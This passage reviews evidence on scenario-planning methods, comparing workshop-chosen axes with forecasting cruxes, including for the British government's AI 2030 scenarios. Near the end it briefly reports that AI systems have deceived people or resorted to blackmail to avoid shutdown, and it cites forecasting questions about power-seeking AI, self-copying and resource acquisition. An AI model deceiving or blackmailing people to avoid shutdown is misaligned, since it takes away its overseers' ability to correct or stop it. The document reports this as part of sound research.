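The interviews also can't show that the model chose better axes, because model-derived scenarios come with calculated results for each policy, which workshop stories usually lack. If analysts ran the same model on four workshop scenarios, those would include figures about trade-offs too. A fairer test would give experts both sets with the same amount of numerical detail, then compare how well each set helped them find a plan's weaknesses.

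### Three techniques taught to intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts several quick ways to write scenarios. In slides from 2015, Dhami and Önkal described a planned experiment to compare three of them, using Britain's possible departure from the European Union as a worked example.

In the "cone of plausibility", an analyst lists drivers such as trade and immigration, and states an assumption about each. The analyst builds a baseline scenario from these assumptions, then adds alternatives and a wildcard, such as Scotland leaving the United Kingdom. In "simple scenarios", the analyst makes a table that marks each driver as good or bad in a best case, a worst case and a baseline. The analyst then drops or changes any driver that doesn't distinguish the scenarios. In the example, immigration didn't distinguish them, so the effect of low immigration replaced it. In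 individual brainstorming, the analyst writes down every idea, then sorts the ideas and ranks them by importance.

The participants were final-year students at Bilkent University in Turkey, not analysts. They had 25 minutes of training and 75 minutes to write scenarios about what would happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The plan was for two trained raters to score the scenarios without knowing which technique had produced them, and to rate how much each student's scenarios differed from one another so that variety could be compared directly.

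Three separate publications, one for each technique, appear to report the results. Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, found that students wrote three scenarios on average, which amounted to a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were more likely to score highly on coherence than on completeness, plausibility, context or the tracing of knock-on effects. The first scenarios students wrote were better than later ones on context and knock-on effects.

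Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2022) studied brainstorming in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*. The 40 students in the study wrote 135 scenarios, and the researchers rated more than half of these as high on each of the five criteria, including 52% for plausibility, 56% for completeness and 98.5% for coherence. Önkal and Dhami (2025) reported on the third technique in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*.

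Each publication describes how one technique performed, and none ranks the three. The coherence scores are still relevant to the debate about formal checking, because if brainstorming alone gets 98.5% of scenarios the top mark, a more elaborate method has almost no room to do better on that scale. But a scenario got the top mark if its ideas didn't contradict each other, which is a weaker requirement than CIB's. A blind comparison of CIB with a workshop would need a stricter scale.

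### Changing one step of a workshop

Some experiments change only one step of a workshop, which makes their results easier to interpret. The best-studied step is listing ideas. In several experiments that Wicke and colleagues cite, people who brainstormed in groups produced fewer and worse ideas than people who worked alone. One cause is "production blocking", in which listening to someone else's idea stops a person from thinking of new ones. Intuitive logics avoids some of this loss by having participants write down factors individually before any discussion.

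The next steps are harder to test. In *IDEAS for Strategic Technology Management*, Piirainen (2010) developed a workshop method in which participants type ideas into a shared computer system and vote on them. Piirainen and colleagues first tried it in three sessions with 29 students, who wrote scenarios for their own university. Each group voted for the ten most important factors and used the top two independent ones as the axes of a matrix. It then had to decide whether each of the other eight would happen in each of the matrix's four corners, a total of 32 decisions.

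The group split almost evenly on many of these votes. Someone who saw only the finished scenario would not know that a factor had been placed in its corner by a narrow margin. The students also found this part of the method confusing and incoherent. On a five-point scale, they rated the results 3.6 for usefulness but only 2.3 for trustworthiness, partly because only students had taken part.

These votes are some of the most specific evidence against the standard matrix. When a group can't say whether a factor goes with a given corner, the two axes don't determine that factor. A facilitator could use close votes to find such factors, then vary their outcomes across scenarios to make the set more diverse.

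Piirainen then dropped the matrix. In the revised method, participants listed possible events, rated their probability and impact, and sorted them into a realistic, a positive and a negative scenario. University staff who tried this version rated its results 4.0 for trustworthiness. But both the method and the participants had changed, and Piirainen acknowledges that the staff may have trusted each other's expertise more than the students did. Coherence barely improved, from 3.0 to 3.2, and in interviews several of the staff complained that the events didn't follow from the factors. No stage had a control group, so the ratings can't show whether the computer system or either version of the method beat an ordinary workshop.

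Piirainen and colleagues later applied the method and a competing one, field anomaly relaxation, to the same question about the Finnish forest industry. Comparisons on a single problem are rare, but Piirainen both helped write the scenarios and compared the methods.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better controlled experiment on how to set the ends of an axis. Workshops usually ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes, to get people to think beyond what they consider probable. The researchers recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of what drives British house prices and COVID-19 deaths in England, with a recent figure for each. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date several months later. Depending on their group, they had to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising"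 values.

The table shows the average distance between the high and low values. The diagrams came in simple and complex versions.

| Instruction | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |

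For house prices, asking for "surprising" values about doubled the range, while asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values widened it only slightly. The results for deaths are less clear. With complex diagrams, "surprising" did not produce a wider range than "plausible", and the huge average for simple diagrams probably comes from a few extremely high guesses.

This result is useful for workshops because changing one word takes no extra effort. It also challenges the common assumption that plausibility is a sign of effective scenarios. Schmidt-Scheele (2020) observes in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios* that this assumption is widespread although little is known about how users judge plausibility. If users judge it much as they judge probability, a plausible set of scenarios will stay close to what they already expect.

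But the participants worked alone and didn't choose axes or write scenarios. A wider range also isn't necessarily a better one. The same problem affects two older experiments that Derbyshire and colleagues describe, by Schoemaker (1993) and by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996). Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, both before and after a simulated scenario exercise, and the researchers used its width to measure perceived uncertainty. Testing whether participants' judgement had improved would require checking whether about 90% of the ranges contained the true value.

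Background information can matter as much as instructions. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, described organisations, including a zoo and a confectionery company, in versions that suggested a high or a low threat. Volunteers then did tasks based on intuitive logics, such as thinking up factors, linking causes and judging impact and predictability. Even very small changes in the information biased the results in several ways. Two similar groups might therefore choose different axes because their organisers worded the briefing differently. A fair comparison of workshops with another method needs the same briefing for both groups, because otherwise differences in the results may come from the briefing rather than the method.

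### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Other researchers have tested whether scenarios help people more than forecasts do. Their experiments can't rank ways of choosing scenarios, because every participant who gets scenarios gets the same ones.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that balanced economic and environmental goals. A computer dashboard let them explore many possible futures and build their own policies. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts.

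Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports a talk in which Parker, who worked on the experiment, described it in more detail. Of the 79 possible strategies, each a combination of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, meaning they did well on average across the futures. Five of those 18 were also robust, meaning they did well over a wide range of futures. Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. The scenario group chose robust strategies more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group more often said they had imagined one future and planned for it.

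This is strong evidence that the way a tool presents uncertainty can change people's decisions. It is less clear that the scenario group decided better. Suppose a cautious strategy earns 75 in a good year and 65 in a bad one, while a bold one earns 110 and 30. If good and bad years are equally likely, both strategies average 70, and most people would prefer the cautious one. If only one year in five is bad, the bold strategy averages 94 and the cautious one 73. Someone who focuses on the worst case may still choose the cautious strategy and give up an average of 21 a year, which makes sense if a bad year would bankrupt them but not otherwise.

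The two versions of the dashboard also differed in that only the forecasts included numerical likelihoods. Participants may have looked harder at bad futures because they had scenarios, or because they weren't told how unlikely those futures were. Adding a group with both scenarios and likelihoods would help separate the two explanations.

If scenarios help users by drawing their attention to the worst futures, the choice of axes should matter, because some axes could leave out bad futures altogether. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same dashboard with different sets of scenarios. The test would then compare ways to choose scenarios, rather than comparing scenarios with forecasts.

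### Stories that seem too likely

Scenarios can also make people worse at judging how likely something is. Parker warns that stories make a future easier to imagine, which can make it seem more probable. Each added detail makes a story more lifelike but can't make it more probable. For example, a hot and urbanised future may feel more likely than a hot future or an urbanised one, though it can't be more likely than either.

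Readers can easily make this mistake with a two-by-two matrix, because every corner combines at least two developments. Suppose a reader first gives each of the four corners a 25% chance, then raises each estimate to 35% after reading that corner's story. The estimates now add up to 140%, but a reader who considers the stories one at a time may not notice the contradiction.

Wicke and colleagues cite work by Chang, Tetlock and others, who argue that techniques such as brainstorming can distort forecasts by making less plausible outcomes seem more credible. They also cite an experiment by Önkal, Goodwin and Gönül, in which adding a second scenario could push people's forecasts too far from the first. This suggests that giving people alternatives doesn't simply cancel the influence of a single scenario.

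However, Tetlock and his colleagues also found that training in scenario thinking made geopolitical forecasts more accurate. The training taught people to consider more possibilities and question their assumptions. It also warned them against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The findings are compatible because the training combined scenarios with safeguards against the errors scenarios can cause. The findings don't show how much of the improvement came from the scenarios.

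A team could use this protection without the rest of the training. If it wants probabilities, it can ask readers to rate all the scenarios together, along with the chance that none of them happens, and check that the total is 100%. Even a team that doesn't want probabilities should expect readers to form their own.

### Readers who were not in the room

Many people who use scenarios did not help make them. For *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo*, Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer (2023) interviewed 22 representatives of 20 Swiss electricity utilities about the energy scenarios that other organisations publish. The interviewees knew of nine scenario studies on average, but 13 of the 22 had used no more than three, and most had studied only a few in detail.

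The interviewees chose scenarios mainly by the publisher's reputation. Among international sources, the International Energy Agency, Shell and BP were popular, while scenarios from research institutions were among the least known and used. Most interviewees thought that scenarios reflected their publishers' views, but didn't mind because they could allow for the bias. Only two mentioned a regular, organised search for new scenarios.

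Many of the interviewees came from an industry list of people interested in scenarios, so the typical utility may use scenarios from even fewer publishers. Better axes would make little difference to these readers unless a publisher they already trusted adopted them. The interviews also show a limit to the benefits of variety within a set. Readers who compare several publishers see a wider range of assumptions than any one set contains, but most of these readers used only a few publishers.

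This means that results from workshop participants may not apply to people who only read the report. It is compatible with the argument that people learn more from scenarios they helped to write.

### What reviewers make of the evidence

Reviewers agree that there is little evidence on whether scenario methods work. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) finds that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have tested the effectiveness of only a few of the many scenario methods. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note that there is also little research on how to judge the quality of a scenario, and propose a method for crisis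 management.

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning and also found a shortage of research on its influence. According to the agency, even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter, or have no firm place in the organisation that should use them. Only the first problem has much to do with the choice of axes, so better axes could improve scenarios without making them more influential.

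According to Parker, experiments are lacking because few people make decisions of this type, their time is expensive, and their tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. As a result, many participants are students or online volunteers, who may respond differently from a board of directors with money at stake.

Some management scholars object to experiments on principle. Derbyshire and colleagues quote Henry Mintzberg, who argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. They reply that experiments can still be valuable if researchers repeat them conceptually, testing the same idea in a different setting instead of copying the original procedure. For example, if "surprising" also widened the range when managers discussed their own market, the result would no longer depend on one artificial task. This is a good defence of experiments on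 single steps of a method, but not of experiments on the effects of a year-long project.

### Checking scenarios against later events

Another approach is to compare the scenarios with what later happens. Wicke and colleagues could do this because Turkey made the decision in question a few weeks after the students wrote about it. The students weren't asked for forecasts, but their first scenarios contained 176. After six months, the researchers found evidence that 44% of these had come true.

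This figure is hard to interpret because nobody made forecasts without writing scenarios, or with a different technique, for comparison. About 78% of the forecasts were also general. One student wrote that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", which would be hard to prove wrong. On the other hand, the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no evidence for it in time, so they may have marked some correct forecasts wrong.

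Foreseeing an event is also not enough if nobody acts on it. Wicke and colleagues cite research finding that American intelligence had produced a worst-case scenario covering some aspects of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, but that decision-makers ignored it. This scenario would count as a success in a retrospective check but as a failure in a study of its users.

The most recent retrospective check is of Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026. An analyst describes the actors, their goals, the possible events and what each event changes, and sets rules that must hold throughout a story. In a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, for example, an embargo can last only as long as the oil cartel stays united. The program then searches for every ending it can reach within a fixed number of events and produces one scenario for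 each. It doesn't rank them by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

In one test, the program started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021, taken from GDELT, a database of events in the news. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios. Five of the 15 pairs go to war in at least one scenario. Three wars actually broke out among these countries by 1 January 2026, and each is the last event in one of the scenarios.

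In another test, the researchers used the program to produce scenarios of how disruptions to four shipping routes could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. The researchers acknowledge that they did not include the production stops of January 2024.

Random picking is a poor baseline for the result on wars, because relations between some of the countries were already hostile in 2021. Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three wars, so the result looks impressive by that comparison. A better baseline would be the five pairs that a well-informed person would have named at the time.

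The shipping result is weaker because the program produced three outcomes for each route, such as a closure, a diversion or both, and almost any serious disruption would match one of them. The test does show that the program can connect such a disruption to its causes and effects, which a list of outcomes doesn't do.

The main problem with both tests is that the designers knew what had happened. Using data from 2021 keeps later events out of the starting position, but the designers still chose the six countries, the shipping routes, the possible events and the limit of five. Someone who remembers a ship stuck in the Suez Canal is more likely to include a blocked canal among the possible events, even when trying to be fair. With a limit of four events or a different group of countries, the program might have missed a war. The designers also decided what counted as a match. They reported a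 miss, which is a sign of good faith, but the tests can't show whether a team that didn't know the future would have written rules that led to the same scenarios.

Abdelwahed and colleagues could get stronger evidence by publishing now the rules and scenarios for the next five years, and having someone else judge them later. The judge should account for how many endings each set contains, since a program that lists every possibility will always include what happens. A workshop could write scenarios on the same topics at the same time, but it would also have to start from the present, because its participants can't forget what has happened since 2021.

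## Crux-derived and workshop-picked axes for AI, side by side

None of the studies described so far compares AI scenarios built on crux-derived axes with AI scenarios built on workshop-picked axes, though such a comparison may exist. The nearest evidence here is from *Conditional Trees*, which tested a way of finding cruxes against questions the public was already forecasting. Published cruxes can also be compared with the axes the British government chose for its AI scenarios.

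### Expert interviews against forecasting websites

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

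The interviewees' ideas were usually too vague to forecast, so staff drafted several versions of each and adjusted the thresholds to keep the outcome uncertain. For example, one expert worried about AI systems blacklisting people. The final question listed several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

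This work produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about the risk of extinction, spent about a minute forecasting each. The researchers used these forecasts, and rankings by five colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to choose questions for a longer survey. Thirteen of the 75 eventually reached that survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where anyone can make forecasts. The researchers had picked these ten mainly because many people had answered them.

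Nine of the 13 interview questions had a higher value of information than any of the website questions. For events by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average website question (p = 0.025). For later dates it was eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Even with a ninefold advantage, the average interview question about 2030 reached only 1.2% of the maximum value. That average also depends heavily on one superforecaster, whose answers gave 25% to the question about people losing access to voting, money or travel. This is most of the reason that question scored 3.55%. Without those answers it would score about 0.5%, and the average for 2030 would fall to about 0.8%, though the interview questions would still score much higher than the others.

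The one-minute filter probably accounts for some of the margin. To check the filter, the researchers included two questions drawn at random from those that both groups of raters put in the bottom half. These two scored 0.14% on average, and the ten website questions scored 0.12%. Two questions are a small sample, but their scores suggest that many of the experts' ideas were no more informative than the questions the public already liked to forecast. The researchers chose from 265 website questions without filtering them for informativeness. If the superforecasters had spent a minute on each of those too, the best ten would probably have scored higher.

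The result also depends on who rates the questions. A separate group of concerned experts rated 11 of the interview questions and two from the websites. The website question about whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040 ranked third among the 13.

### Questions and scenarios

A workshop's top factors would probably score better than the popular website's questions did, and so be a harder benchmark. Workshop participants rank factors by their impact on a focal issue, which is a rough attempt to find informative ones, whereas McCaslin and colleagues point out that people often forecast a question because they find it important in itself, not because they could learn about something else from its answer.

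Checking this would take little extra work. The same staff could turn a workshop's highest-ranked factors into precise questions and mix them, unlabelled, into the same survey. Each added question would take a forecaster another 20 minutes.

Even that would test only the questions, because a high value of information doesn't show that two axes are independent, that the scenarios built on them differ in other ways, or that anyone plans better after reading them. McCaslin and colleagues did come close to making a scenario set. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions, two of which form a two-by-two matrix. One is whether experts will conclude by 2030 that small groups could soon make extinction-level pathogens cheaply. The other is whether AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding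 effectively.

The superforecasters gave the corner where both happen a 2.8% chance. Their average estimate of extinction risk rises from 0.94% to 6.21% in that corner. Workshops don't normally produce such figures, which a team can use to see how much a corner matters and how unlikely it is. But nobody wrote the four stories, so they couldn't be judged.

The scores also rest on what forecasters say would change their minds. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of belief directly, using prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities. Eight AI models wrote cruxes for 293 market questions. The study compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before a crux was settled with its average price in the 24 hours after. The three strongest models did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times.

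Stronger models have come out since, and each crux had to be settled within a 30-day window, which rules out most of what matters for AI in 2030. Still, the result suggests that a question can sound like a crux and barely change anyone's view. Dai and colleagues scored any crux too vague to settle as zero, so a workshop axis such as "safety" would also get zero until someone turned it into specific events.

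### How the British government chose its axes

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote five AI scenarios in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that desk research and expert workshops produced a list of 27 uncertainties. The team grouped these into five axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation, and then described two extreme outcomes for each axis.

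Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team compared every end with every other, removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, and kept 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five combinations. More than 70 experts contributed to the project. The axes came from a workshop process, but the team combined them using morphological analysis instead of a two-by-two matrix.

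| 2023 scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).*

Two of the five axes, access and safety, move together. Both scenarios with open access have low safety, and all three with controlled access have high safety. An official who tested a policy on these scenarios would therefore never test it against a dangerous system controlled by one large company, or a safe system with open access. The range of cooperation is also narrow, since no scenario scores above 3. These gaps appeared even though the scenarios use more axes than a two-by-two matrix, and either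 the check for implausible combinations or the experts' vote could have caused them.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update published in June, keeps the five existing axes because the team judged that they still captured the main uncertainties. The team added labour displacement as a sixth because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects jobs. It also rewrote the evidence and the stories with help from workshops and peer reviewers. The update fills two of the gaps, since the new "Take-Off" scenario has unsafe systems under concentrated control and "Augmented Growth" combines fairly high security with international cooperation. But the team inherited most of its axes from 2023 and did not rank them afresh against other candidates.

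### Where the two lists overlap

The table matches the British axes with questions from the conditional-trees study. The percentages show each question's value of information about extinction by 2100, as a share of the maximum.

| British axis | Closest question | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will AI match human intelligence by 2040? (from a website) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
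| Safety | Will the world still lack a human-level AI system that is reliably aligned in 2070? | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Safety | Will developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it sought power? | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Use | Will AI systems be buying over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own by 2030? | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Access, cooperation | By 2030, will the US and China be in an AI spending race, or will private investment be very high with no dominant company? | 0.26% | 0.37% |
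| Labour displacement (2026) | By 2050, will AI fill whole executive roles at top companies, or will research productivity exceed its 1930 level? | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| None | Will experts conclude by 2030 that cheap extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| None | Will AI systems shut many people out of voting, money or travel by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |

Safety is the clearest overlap, because it is a British axis and at least one question about it scored well with each group. The last two questions have no axis of their own, but GO-Science does address their subjects. The 2026 update lists biological weapons under malicious use, which is part of its security axis.

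This is a poor test of access and cooperation, which look weak here. The closest question joins two different conditions with "or", so a yes doesn't show which one was met. The scores also measure only what an answer reveals about extinction. GO-Science wrote for departments responsible for schools, transport, justice and much else, and AI's effect on jobs matters to most of them whether or not it has any bearing on extinction.

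The two groups of raters agreed with each other even less than the lists do. The correlation between their rankings of the 13 questions they both rated is close to zero. Only four to six experts rated each question, so much of this may be noise. But a team that wanted crux-derived axes would get a different pair from the sceptics than from the concerned experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had the same result. A team that uses crux-derived axes therefore needs to specify whose cruxes they are.

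### What events had settled by December 2026

Events have ruled out the low end of two of the five axes from 2023, capability and use. Low capability meant gradual improvement and systems that respond only when a person calls on them. According to METR figures that GO-Science cites, the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Low use meant few attractive products and little place for AI in daily life, but ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

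The 2026 update moved both ends of the scales. A score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026 on the capability axis, and still means widespread use on the adoption axis. The "AI Disappoints" scenario became "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The outcomes on both axes remain uncertain. Nobody knows whether AI will outperform experts at almost everything by 2030, and only about one in four British firms used AI in early 2026.

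The access axis has a different problem, because both ends have partly come true. One end combined ownership by large companies with high investment in each model, and the other combined open-source models with low investment. Investment by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, yet GO-Science reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed ones after about three months. The axis treated ownership, openness and cost as one dimension, much as UNDP's axis did with speed and fairness.

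Safety and cooperation are still uncertain. GO-Science says that no known method can ensure that models do what their operators intend. It also finds international cooperation increasingly fragmented, and has made the high end of that axis less optimistic. High cooperation meant shared resources and less conflict in 2023, but in the update it means that countries agree on standards for governing AI while rivalry and military use continue.

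An axis can also stop being useful to one user while remaining useful to others. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three scenarios that include it. Its main question was how the health and care system would use advanced AI.

Most of the leading cruxes from the adversarial collaboration have deadlines around 2030, so they can't be answered "no" before then, though they could be answered "yes" at any time. GO-Science describes AI systems that have deceived people or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, but the collaboration's best crux also requires testers to find that a system can copy itself and acquire resources. This precision is an advantage of using cruxes as axes, because people can tell when a crux has expired, whereas they can argue for years about an axis like "access".

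### What carries over from climate, energy and water

Researchers often borrow methods for AI from older fields. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques AI companies could use from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They strongly recommend Delphi surveys, recommend scenario analysis, and give cross-impact analysis their weakest endorsement. They chose techniques that can handle rare disasters and interacting events, which is sensible, but the choice is based on how well the techniques suit the problem rather than on trials on AI.

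Results that follow from logic apply to AI without being tested there. If two axes depend on each other, some corners of the matrix will be hard to fill, whether the axes describe emissions or AI. British access and safety scores show the same pattern as the two climate axes that Schweizer examined. CIB also can't identify a missing factor, whatever the field.

Findings about how people work in groups probably carry over to AI too, since most of those experiments had little to do with climate or water. People who brainstorm aloud will presumably block each other's ideas about AI as well. But the findings about which factors matter don't carry over. Good governance linked the two climate axes because of what the experts believed about farming, schooling and energy, and someone would have to ask AI experts which factors matter for AI.

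Scenario discovery loses the most value when it is applied to AI. Analysts in the Inland Empire study had a model of the local water supply, so they could find that a 3% fall in groundwater capture mattered. For AI, GO-Science lists assumptions about computing power, efficiency and costs that it calls highly uncertain, and it recommends more modelling. An analyst could build a model on those assumptions, but a threshold like the 3% one would reflect the modeller's guesses more than facts about AI.

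Methods that rely on judgement need no such model, but the judgement may be worse. Some participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for experts. Others doubted that forecasting skill would extend to such a new and technical subject. Many forecasters in the conditional-trees study also struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that didn't contradict each other.

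AI experts also seem to disagree more than the climate experts did. In the climate study, two panels filled in the same matrix and agreed on most of the main results. On AI, the sceptics and the concerned experts hardly agree on which questions are informative. Evaluating each camp's cross-impact matrix separately, instead of averaging the two matrices, is therefore more important for AI than for climate.

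AI also changes faster, so slowness is a bigger drawback in a method. Climate researchers used the SRES scenarios for more than a decade, while the low end of the British capability axis lasted less than three years. The conditional-trees project took 17 months, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of it. Publishing scenarios can also take more time than choosing their axes. GO-Science did the research for a companion paper in about six months, with deadlines it admits were often unreasonable, but the scenarios from that work did not come out in full until April 2025, and the update replaced them 14 months later.

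### Method, experts and hours

If crux-derived axes turned out better than workshop axes, something other than the search for cruxes might explain the difference. In the conditional-trees study, the questions that did best came from experts instead of the public. Interviewers asked those experts what would change their minds, trained staff worded the questions, and forecasters filtered them. Any of these steps could improve a question. An ordinary workshop with the same experts, staff and filter might have done as well.

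The choice of experts affects the topics too. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funders and their own networks, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. GO-Science consulted people from universities, companies and government departments. It isn't surprising that McCaslin and colleagues' list has more about AI systems escaping control and GO-Science's has more about jobs and trade. If the two groups had swapped methods, each might still have ended up with similar topics.

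Hours are easier to compare. The adversarial collaboration took participants roughly 1,200 hours in total, if the median participants were typical. A two-day workshop for eight people takes 128 hours. People with almost ten times as long to think might find better axes by any method. But crux-finding can take less time. In the conditional-trees study, the interviews took about 24 hours, the one-minute forecasts about 10, and the superforecasters' main survey about 35. That is about 70 hours, roughly the same as a one-day workshop for eight or nine people, although the staff spent many more hours writing questions.

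### A test of the two methods

A fair test would compare the two methods using similar groups. The organisers could recruit people who know AI well and put them in groups of eight, each with four members who are very worried about AI and four who are not. They would then randomly assign each group a method. Every group would get two days, the same briefing, an equally experienced facilitator and the same focal question, such as whether a licensing scheme would prevent serious AI accidents.

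The workshop groups would list, cluster and rank factors in the usual way. In the crux groups, members would name events that would change their answer to the focal question and give conditional forecasts for each. They would then take the two most informative events that don't depend strongly on each other and broaden them into axes. Each group would then write four scenarios, with the same instructions and length for all groups.

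Each group should find its own pair of axes. It would take less work to have one panel per method produce a single pair and give each pair to half of the groups, but that would compare two pairs of axes, not two methods. If the crux panel happened to choose well, every group that received its axes would benefit, and adding more groups wouldn't correct for this.

An editor would put the scenarios into one style, as in the blind comparison suggested earlier for CIB. Axis labels would need particular care, since one that begins "Will testers find by 2030" would reveal which method produced it. To check the blinding, the judges could also guess which method each group had used. If they guessed right much more than half the time, they could still tell the methods apart.

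The judges would need a separate task for each of the three yardsticks:

- **Consistency:** Experts from outside the groups rate how well the parts of each scenario fit together.
- **Diversity:** Raters record each scenario's outcomes on factors that no group has seen, and the organisers calculate the distances between scenarios.
- **Usefulness:** Officials who took no part receive one set of scenarios and a draft licensing scheme. Judges count how many of the scheme's weaknesses they find, using a list that other specialists drew up beforehand.

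Asking the officials which scenarios they liked would not be enough, because the experts Parker and colleagues interviewed found different types of scenario useful for different purposes.

The number of groups determines how small a difference the test can detect. Eight people who write one set of scenarios together provide one result, not eight. Suppose the organisers want to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call large. The average crux group would then do better than about 79% of the workshop groups. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of groups per method is about

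n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.8² ≈ 24.5,

and a correction for small samples raises it to 26. That makes 52 groups, or 416 people. A medium difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take 64 groups per method, or 1,024 people.

Finding 416 suitable people would be hard but not unrealistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey, recruited 272 experts with relevant jobs or publications, and 79% of them completed all three rounds. If the same share finished this test, the organisers would need to start with about 530 people. Attending a two-day workshop in person is also a bigger commitment than answering an online survey. Using groups of four instead of eight would halve the number of people needed, but the smaller workshops may work differently.

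Using three yardsticks also makes a false positive more likely. If the methods were equal and the three results were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 14%. A stricter threshold for each yardstick would fix this, but it would raise the requirement to about 35 groups per method, or 560 people. A solution that needs fewer people is for the organisers to announce beforehand which yardstick counts most. They would need to decide that anyway, because the results could easily conflict. For example, two cruxes about the same focal question might help officials find weaknesses in a plan but produce a narrower set of futures than a workshop would.
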